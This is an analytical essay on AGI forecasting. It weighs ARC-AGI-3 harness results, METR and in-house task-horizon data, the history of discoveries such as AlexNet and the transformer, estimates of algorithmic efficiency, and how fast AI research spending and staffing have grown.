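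### The gap between the two harnesses

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning but leaves it a record of its moves and the short notes it chose to keep. When OpenAI examined this harness in July, it dropped the oldest entries once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own setup keeps the reasoning and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

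OpenAI tried both setups on GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. Sol had the same weights in both runs, so the gain did not come from a new discovery. Some of the model's apparent failure to learn occurred because the test made it forget.

Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management and its reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than thinking longer at each move. But changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness, while keeping the reasoning roughly tripled Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effects of the model and the harness.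 TNW's launch coverage had made the same mistake.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. That seems a little strict, since a human player doesn't forget the plan between moves. On either harness, the result is good evidence that current methods can produce quick adaptation to something unfamiliar, though not the lasting learning Byrnes has in mind.

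Astra's play is also relevant to LeCun's complaint about world models. The model kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were, which rules governed them and which actions it should take next. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. A system that can write down how an unfamiliar game works and then beat most people at it has something like a usable world model, at least for games. However, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize stresses that they don't capture the open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that it is AGI.

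Chollet's suspicion about ARC-AGI-2 could also apply here, though somewhat less strongly, because inventing a wide range of good games is harder than inventing grid puzzles. Twenty-five of the games are public, and a developer could in principle generate thousands of similar ones for a model to practice on. ARC Prize doesn't report how much practice of this kind Astra had.

### Long problems, on tests and at work

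Mathematics offers some evidence on RAND's third criterion, performance on long problems. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch issued a corrected version in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale can't explain a rise from 5% to 98%, but they make the early score less informative. A program can check the answers to these problems, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is best suited to such tasks, so success there is weak evidence about work that can't be graded automatically.

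METR, which evaluates AI models, measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, against 185 days in 2024. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a serious possibility, and it didn't happen. By May 2026, though, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

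That is near the limit of what can be measured, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The chart therefore wouldn't show whether a later model was much better or only slightly better.

A horizon also depends a good deal on how much reliability one demands. Suppose a task consists of many equal steps and a model has the same chance p of getting through each. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the length at which it still succeeds with probability q is

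n = ln q / ln p.

Going from 50% to 80% reliability then divides the horizon by ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1. Mythos Preview's horizon actually fell at least fourfold, from 16 hours or more to about four hours. Under the same assumption, an employer who needs 95% reliability would have to divide the 50% horizon by 13.5.

The most serious evidence against the optimistic reading comes from AI companies' own figures. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its models succeeded at its own researchers' tasks, broken down by task length and month. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam read the models' horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, as flat at about 15 minutes from January to July. By November, OpenAI had extended its figures and Google had released similar ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,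 published that month, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. He finds some growth between June and October, but far less than forecasters had expected.

Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code can be as much as ten times faster. Even a full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times unexplained.

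Even a 33-fold gap would be only about five doublings. If the horizon on real work grew as fast as the one on the benchmark, it would reach the benchmark's current level in roughly two to three years, depending on whether one uses Greenblatt's doubling time for 2025 or the longer-run average. Naam's claim about slow growth is therefore a stronger objection than his claim about the gap, because without growth the horizon on real work would never reach that level.

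However, slow growth on real tasks might not mean slow improvement, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As models get better, researchers may go from delegating only well-defined 15-minute tasks to also delegating vague ones that take just as long. The success rate on 15-minute tasks could then stay flat even as the models improve a lot. Task lengths alone don't show how much this happened. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would give much better evidence.

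If the slow growth is real, Naam's figures are compatible with two explanations. Models may fail because their instructions were vague, in which case they may only need better tools or more access to the project's files. They may also fail because they lack the knowledge that a researcher picks up over months on one project, which looks much more like the continual-learning gap.

### Where the evidence is thinner

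Critics often add that models need too many examples. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* mentions MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th without training on it. Astra does roughly what MuZero could not, since it learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. But none of these benchmarks covers subjects where Astra's pretraining helps little, which is where it would need too many examples if it still has that weakness.

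Models still have trouble with work in the ordinary world. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its presenter calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

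Robots are further behind. In 2025, people still had to divide pick-and-place tasks into stages for V-JEPA 2's robot arm. But general AI here concerns cognitive work, so a robot's clumsiness counts against it only if it comes from a general weakness in learning rather than from poor hardware or too little movement data.

### Were reasoning models the missing idea?

It is harder to decide whether the reasoning models of 2024 count as a new idea. In the ARC Prize announcement about o3, Chollet called the model a genuine breakthrough. He argued that nobody could have got such results by putting more computation into GPT-4, and concluded that "further progress is about new ideas".

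He thinks of a language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves and runs one of them, which works well until a task needs a program that isn't in the store. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, meaning written sequences of reasoning steps, while a second model judges which look promising. The chain it settles on amounts to a new program made out of old parts. He acknowledged that this was speculation. He thought the approach was limited because the steps are in ordinary language, so another model has to judge them, whereas a computer could test code by running it. He also believed that the system depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labeled, so it could not teach itself as AlphaZero did.

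If Chollet is right, reasoning models satisfy one of the two criteria for a large discovery, because they gave systems an ability that the older method could not reach at any practical scale. The case is weaker than it first looked. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. Years earlier, programs that simply enumerated possible rules had scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's tiny transformer has now matched o3's lower score, though on the public tasks, which are easier to obtain, so other methods could evidently achieve the ability that ARC-AGI-1 measures.

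It could also be called another form of scaling, in which developers spend more computation while the model answers. The ingredients (a transformer, reinforcement learning and search) were all known, and Chollet himself notes that Hassabis had hinted at the combination in June 2023. Performance also rose with computation, as o3 gained about 12 percentage points from a 172-fold increase, which is a little over seven doublings at 1.6 points each. Progress was then steady but not spectacular for some time. In August 2025 Greenblatt noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps.

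On balance, the reasoning models look like a medium-sized idea that opened up a new direction for scaling. This fits the estimate that the shift to them was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. The idea may turn out to be bigger, because a gain that grows with scale is one mark of a large discovery, and Astra's results suggest that this gain may still be growing. However, OpenAI made other changes too, so the gain from reasoning can't be isolated.

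If reasoning training was a missing idea, people who said in 2023 that language models needed one were right, but the wait was short. If it was more scaling, they were wrong about the need. An optimist therefore can't use reasoning training as evidence both that no new idea is necessary and that new ideas arrive quickly. The term "language model" also now covers systems trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so a critic who said in 2023 that language models would hit a wall may have been talking about something that developers no longer build.

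Chollet's position has changed less than the systems have. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still maintained that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expects the field to move toward systems that adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions. He was also an early reviewer of ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which describes the model as a step change. These views are consistent because he objected to relying on pretraining alone. Developers stopped doing that at about the time he objected, so nobody has run the experiment that could prove him wrong.

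### Predictions of a ceiling

*A Bear Case*, a post written before GPT-5 came out, made predictions specific enough to check. It forecast that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would continue the pattern, with subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". This held up fairly well for about a year. Greenblatt saw no great leap in GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, a test whose designers tried to rule out meaningless jumps. But Astra then scored 62.7% on that test with the same harness.

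That jump is hard to call subtle. But the post used "GPT-6" to mean a model with a vastly larger training run that might arrive by 2029, and the product now called GPT-6 may not fit that description. Anyone who dismissed benchmark jumps in advance can also dismiss this one. The forecast was also about real-world usefulness, and on that point Naam's figures support it more than ARC Prize's do.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites weak scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as one reason for its prediction. That reason is now much weaker, though the prediction may still come true. ARC Prize's expectation about efficiency was the most clearly wrong, because ARC Prize specified a quantity and then measured it.

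Forecasters who predicted that language models would stall on a particular test have therefore done badly, and models have been beating the tests sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months if one accepts OpenAI's context management. In 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems improving themselves, neither of which is easy for ordinary humans. This may be a sign that puzzles of the kind Chollet described are running out, at least those that fit on a screen and have a clear solution.

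None of this can prove that there is no ceiling. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, consider it possible that progress will continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade. They think it may equally be the case that the current paradigm reaches its natural limits by then. Past growth can't decide between these possibilities, because growth toward a ceiling looks almost exactly like unlimited growth until the ceiling is close. Suppose an ability y follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling at L. Its growth rate is

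k(1 − y/L),

where k is the rate it would have with no ceiling at all. When y has reached a tenth of L, growth is only 10% slower than it would otherwise be. A doubling time of 135 days would become 150 days, a change that would be lost among estimates that have ranged from 135 to 210.

In METR's figures, a horizon of 16 hours could be rising toward a limit of 160 hours, about a month of work, and the data so far would barely show that limit. A model that stopped there could do an impressive range of separate projects, but it would fail at about the point where people start to rely on what they have learned on the job.

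## Have past advances in AI come from single large discoveries?

If today's methods have a ceiling, how the field got past earlier ones is the best guide to how it might get past this one. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to current language models. The table lists his dates alongside other dates in the history of the same ideas.

| Landmark | Alexander's date | Another date that matters |
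|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | 1943: Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts describe artificial neurons mathematically |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1967 | 1986: a practical way to train several layers becomes widely known |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| Transformer, language models | 2017 | 2014: attention appears in a translation program |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | 2017: researchers train a simulated robot on people's preferences |
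| Reasoning at answer time | 2024 | 2022: asking models to reason step by step improves their answers |

Few of these advances were sudden. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple neural network, in the late 1950s. According to Transformer, the New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. But by 1971 the field had largely turned to hand-written rules.

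The multilayer perceptron looks like a large discovery mainly in hindsight. A stack of layers can represent much more complicated patterns than one layer can, but for about two decades researchers had no widely known way to train the stack. Training on human feedback is an older idea that became useful as models grew, because by 2022 language models had a lot of knowledge that the training could draw out. ChatGPT became popular suddenly, using a method that was already five years old. Reasoning at answer time also combined known techniques, though results came quickly once developers trained models for it.

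After 1967, the gaps between Alexander's dates shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two. Discoveries may be coming faster, but the list is also more detailed for recent years. It includes chatbots but leaves out backpropagation, a training method from 1986 that arguably mattered more. Waiting times calculated from such a list depend on which discoveries it includes.

### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at the main object in a photograph. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto failed to identify the object in 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Computer vision researchers switched to deep learning within a couple of years. The win depended on three things that had developed separately.

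Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to a network's error, working back from the output through the layers. One backward pass produces all the gradients that gradient descent uses. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it well known in 1986, and a few years later Yann LeCun used it to train a network that read handwritten digits. His network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small set of weights to every part of an image. AlexNet was a much bigger network of this type, with 60 million parameters.

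Graphics processors, developed for video games, carry out many multiplications at once. The Toronto team needed two of them for five to six days.

The examples came from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had presented in 2009. The contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of the photographs, in 1,000 categories.

Earlier results show roughly what the parts could do without the full combination. Backpropagation alone was enough to recognize digits but not ordinary photographs. Entrants in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests had the data but mostly used other methods, and the winners' error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2011 a team in Switzerland combined backpropagation with graphics processors and won a contest in recognizing traffic signs, a narrower task with far fewer images. Each part was necessary for the 2012 result, so it makes little sense to assign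 each a percentage of the credit.

The team also made smaller improvements. Many older networks passed each neuron's output through an S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every layer, so over eight layers, ignoring the weights, the correction could shrink to 0.25⁸, or about 0.000015 of its original size. AlexNet used a function with a slope of one for all positive inputs, which other researchers had already tried. It also used dropout, a recent idea from the same laboratory, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them.

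The 2012 result was new mostly because it showed that an old kind of network worked extremely well at this size. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected it to improve further with just faster chips and larger datasets.

### From attention to the transformer

In 2014, neural translation programs used one recurrent network to read a sentence and another to write the translation. Everything the writer knew about the sentence had to fit into a list of numbers of fixed length, and long sentences suffered. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the writer look back at every word of the original. For the i-th word of the translation, it received the mixture

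c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j,

where h_j represents the j-th word of the original and the weights α_ij add up to one. The network learned to put most of the weight on the relevant words. This was attention, added to a recurrent network.

Over the next two years, other researchers simplified the attention calculation and applied it between words within a single text. In 2016 a Google team used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, a member of that team, also helped invent the transformer.

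"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) removed recurrence entirely from its translation model, the transformer. Without recurrence, the network had no way to represent word order, so the team added a signal marking each word's position. The team also ran several attention calculations side by side, so that each could pick up different relations between words. Other components, including the shortcuts that carry information past a layer, came from earlier work.

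The main practical gain was speed. A recurrent network can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, while a transformer in training processes all the words at once, which suits graphics processors. The drawback is that a transformer compares every word with every other, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons.

The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, about two points above the best earlier systems. That was a good result for machine translation, but it gave little sign of what later models would do. Alexander's entry for 2017 also treats the transformer and the language model as one advance, although OpenAI's first GPT came a year later and its successors needed several more years of scaling.

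### How to measure progress in algorithms

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain, the saving in computation at equal performance. Gundlach and colleagues report Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's estimate that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 15 months.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the computation required to reach a given level of performance halving roughly every eight months. Figures like this suggest a steady series of discoveries.

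Ho himself now has doubts about such figures. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he describes two ways of obtaining them. One is to choose a level of ability, find successive models that reach it, and fit a line to the computation each needed, but often there are only a handful of such models. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to computation and time. In his own version, he assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given moment, which is plainly false, and a critic calculated that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

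Published estimates of how much more efficient AI methods become each year range from 1.1 to 300 times. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At a tenfold yearly rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

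### Taking the transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold figure. They tested components by changing one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function, for example, made training 17% more efficient, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains from separate improvements don't multiply. Multiplying the gains from four newer components predicts a transformer about 3.4 times as efficient as an early one, but the measured difference was only about 1.3 times. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T because nothing around it fits. They also found that papers introducing an improvement tend to report larger gains than later papers testing it. Both effects inflate any estimate made by combining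 published gains.

Extrapolating their results to the computing budgets of 2023, the team arrived at a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, which is close to

352 × 3.7 × 2.6.

The factor of 352 came from the move from LSTMs to transformers, the 3.7 from the better balance of data and model size that developers adopted in 2022, and the 2.6 from everything else counted. Because these gains multiply, their shares of the progress have to be calculated from logarithms. The transformer then accounts for 72%, the rebalancing for about 16%, and all the smaller changes for about 12%.

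The transformer's share is so large because its advantage grows with computation. In the team's fits, the reducible error falls as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.089) for the early transformer, so the advantage grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.089), or about C^0.25. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by about 1.8, and seven such increases multiply it by more than fifty.

A single discovery that makes the curve steeper can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example in which the field switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of computation until 2025. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows tenfold over those years, the usual method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms haven't changed since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues get the same effect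 with realistic numbers. A series of increasingly large transformers with the same design gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers.

These results are the best quantitative evidence that one idea mattered far more than the rest, but the extrapolation leaves the total very uncertain. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, although the two largest changes would still account for most of it. The list of changes is also incomplete. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work suggesting that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, gain more with scale than the twofold improvement the team assumed. Finally, the measure counts operations, so it doesn't capture the transformer's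 advantage in running them in parallel.

The team also didn't test the effect of data, which is a bigger omission. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that did. Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. The models were small, and careful filtering probably matters less for large ones, which have more capacity to spare for mediocre text. Patel also warns that efficiency gains understate the value of design work, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

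All the designs in that experiment were transformers. Publicly known progress in pretraining since 2019 therefore seems to have come from better text and many modest design changes, with nothing comparable to the move from LSTMs to transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who describes a similar mix inside the companies, with frequent gains of about 1.2 times, some of about two times and occasionally one of about ten times.

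### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, asks how often technologies leap ahead of their own trends. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, according to AI Impacts (2019), and eventually studied 38 trends. They measured each jump in years:

jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years elapsed.

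If a record had been rising by two a year and went from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five, or a jump of 95 years.

Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century's worth of progress, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. Jumps of this size occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so ordinary technologies probably have fewer.

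AlexNet's improvement was equal to less than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, then by 10.5 points in 2012, when AlexNet won. That puts AlexNet about 3.4 years ahead of the earlier trend, though this estimate is rough because the trend is based on only two contests. The ratings of the best chess programs also showed no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

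Some of the great leaps had gradual causes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that airplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly far enough to cross. When they could, in 1919, all the earlier gains in speed showed up in the record at once. AI may have similar thresholds, since an agent that fails one step in ten is of little use for a long task but may become very useful when it fails only one in a thousand.

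Other discoveries mattered mainly because they sped up later progress. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The transformer similarly increased how much AI improved with added computation. A study of sudden jumps can easily miss discoveries like this, so single ideas could have been important to AI even though its record is smooth.

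### Hanson's case for small gains

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that most of the value in innovation, including in AI, comes from many small innovations. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample because it discarded human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one large gain, like one big earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of the overall pattern, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

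Hanson also proposed a test based on citations, since important papers collect more of them. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields show nearly the same distribution. If progress in machine learning came in larger lumps, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields, but Hanson expected that they wouldn't be.

Citations are a weak measure of this. As he acknowledged, they might reflect only how a paper ranks within its field, in which case every field would look alike however uneven its progress was. A commenter raised a different problem, using the atomic bomb as an example. Many small improvements led up to the bomb, but they added nothing to explosive yield until the last ones made an explosion possible.

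The transformer paper appeared four months before AlphaGo Zero, so it was already out when Hanson wrote his post, which doesn't mention it. People arguing about whether AI progress comes in large lumps were discussing AlphaGo Zero, although the transformer was one such lump.

Hanson's view of intelligence has also held up less well than his view of innovation. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. That view is hard to reconcile with the wide range of abilities that models gain from pretraining.

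### What to expect of a decisive discovery

Hanson can be largely right, and so can Gundlach and colleagues, because the size of a discovery depends on where one draws its boundaries. The transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in efficiency if it is counted as one change, but it looks more like Hanson's picture of many small improvements if it is divided into attention in 2014, the simplification of attention over the next two years, the removal of recurrence in 2017 and a great deal of scaling afterward. The difference between needing one large discovery and needing many small improvements is therefore less sharp than it sounds.

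If general AI does need another large idea, some version of it may well have been published already. Alexander thinks that if scaling ever stalls, the leading companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then resume. Attention and backpropagation were both available before they became decisive, but attention took three years and backpropagation took 26. Backpropagation became decisive only once there were faster chips and a million labeled photographs. We also remember the old ideas that eventually worked, although far more never did. A few months therefore seems too optimistic unless the missing idea needs only computation, which the companies already have in abundance.

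More computation might make a good idea easier to recognize. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer by now, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM by perhaps a hundred times at today's scale, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. The same idea may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues think some methods could do worse than existing ones until they are scaled up. A laboratory that judged a new method for continual learning only by its results in small models could easily reject the right one. It would do better to check how quickly the method improves as computation increases.

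## How much has AI research grown, and how much of it looks for new ideas?

One argument for expecting a missing idea to be found soon is that the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. Astral Codex Ten says it has grown at "an unprecedented pace for a scientific field", but gives no figure. Most of the growth reported in the news is in money and data centers, which can grow enormously without adding many researchers.

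### People and papers

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumed, based on recent data, that the number of AI researchers would grow 11% a year until 2036. After that he assumed 4% a year, the average growth of American research and development over the previous 80 years. A field growing 11% a year doubles in 6.6 years and is 2.8 times as large after ten, while one growing 4% a year takes almost 18 years to double.

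His forecast starts from the end of 2020, before ChatGPT, so the true rate since then may be higher. Publication counts offer a rough check. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and about 242,000 in 2023, an increase of 9% a year. AI's share of computer science publications rose from about 22% to about 42% over the same decade, which implies that computer science as a whole grew by less than a quarter. A lot of the growth in AI therefore came from computer scientists who switched to AI or started calling their existing work AI.

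Conference submissions have risen faster. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received about 1,800 papers in 2015, 9,500 in 2020 and 21,600 in 2025. That is a twelvefold increase in ten years, or 28% a year, but growth slowed from about 39% a year in the first half of the decade to 18% in the second. Any rush of new researchers set off by ChatGPT is hard to see in these numbers.

Staff counts at the leading laboratories are the least useful measure of how much AI research has grown. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, taken from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. That looks like very fast growth for a five-year-old company, but the 5,300 include salespeople and lawyers. Many of the researchers also came from other laboratories, and hiring them did not make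 the field any larger.

### Computation and money

Computing capacity has grown much faster than any count of people or papers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each laboratory's capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise. The electrical power for this capacity rose only about 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt.

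Much of that capacity serves customers. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's computation in 2025 was split about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D took nearly three-quarters of the spending. Total capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so if the split in spending roughly matches the split in capacity, R&D capacity grew about threefold.

Spending on computation rose even more slowly than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computation in 2024, with a projected $9 billion for 2025. Part of the difference arises because the capacity figures are snapshots from each December, while the spending figures cover the whole year.

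Figures based on Anthropic's prospectus are firmer but cover a shorter period. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $1.2 billion on computation for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't report this spending separately. "Internal use" includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, including some who work on marketing.

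| Measure | Period | Growth | Yearly rate | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Assumed from data to about 2020 | 2.8 times per decade | 11% | Predates ChatGPT | Davidson |
| AI publications | 2013–2023 | 2.4 times | 9% | Includes relabeled computer science | AI Index |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2015–2025 | 12 times | 28% | Counts rejected and resubmitted papers | NeurIPS |
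| OpenAI's spending on R&D computation | 2024–2025 | 1.8 times | 80% | Second figure is a projection | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on computation for training, research and internal use | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 4.9 times | 390% | Estimated, and not all research | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 17 times | 310% | Includes serving users | Epoch AI |

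The three rows about computation describe single companies in their best years. The whole field must have grown more slowly, because it includes universities and older laboratories that had large research budgets long before 2023.

### Is the pace unprecedented?

The American space program grew faster in the 1960s than AI research has recently. NASA's budget rose from about $0.4 billion in 1960 to about $5.9 billion in 1966, or 57% a year. The number of people working on its programs, mostly for contractors, grew from under 50,000 to roughly 400,000, or more than 40% a year. Davidson's figure for growth in the number of AI researchers is far lower, at 11% a year. NeurIPS submissions grew about 39% a year from 2015 to 2020, nearly as fast as the space program's workforce, but they measure papers rather than people, and their growth has since slowed to less than half that rate.

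Leaving out engineers would shrink the count for both fields, since most of those people were building rockets rather than doing science, and a large part of the staff at an AI company is also building things. Calling the growth in people "unprecedented" therefore looks wrong, or at least unproven. AI has probably been growing two or three times as fast as research in general, which is fast but not unheard of. The word may well be accurate for the computation available for experiments, since NASA never quadrupled anything on this scale two years in a row.

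The relevant growth in AI research since 2015 may be about threefold if large ideas come mainly from people thinking, but it could be a hundredfold or more if they come mainly from running experiments.

### Why the measures disagree

Research spending and the number of researchers grow at different rates partly because salaries rise. If a laboratory's payroll triples while average pay doubles, it has only 1.5 times as many researchers, and some of them may have been doing the same work elsewhere for lower pay.

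A bigger reason is that laboratories now spend most of their research money on computers. Epoch AI analyzed the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish when they sold shares in January 2026. For every dollar spent on all its staff, MiniMax spent about $3.00 on R&D computation, and Z.ai spent about $2.50. Growth in budgets like these mostly gives each researcher more chips.

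The same page shows how unreliable such figures are before a company has to disclose its finances. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for computation. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives the actual figures as $12.65 billion and $7.33 billion. The estimate for computation was close, but Anthropic's other expenses were almost twice as high as estimated.

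The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of research growth. Careers depend on publishing, so researchers can divide the same results among more papers, and language models have made papers quicker to write. A paper that reports a 1% improvement counts as much as the one that introduced the transformer.

Capital spending is the most misleading measure of how much AI research has grown. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Nearly all of that goes to buildings, chips and power that will be used to train and serve models for years. Adding it to the laboratories' budgets would also count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from companies like these.

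Even the contracts are easy to misread. Anthropic's reported plan to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure almost certainly covers many years, although The Korea Times says the money will be spent "in coming year". The company had only about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and Thezvi quotes a report that its cloud agreements come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years.

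### What the research computers do

OpenAI's 2024 budget is the best-documented case. Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brings research spending to $2 billion and total R&D, including training, to $5 billion. Assuming three years would bring the total to $6 billion.

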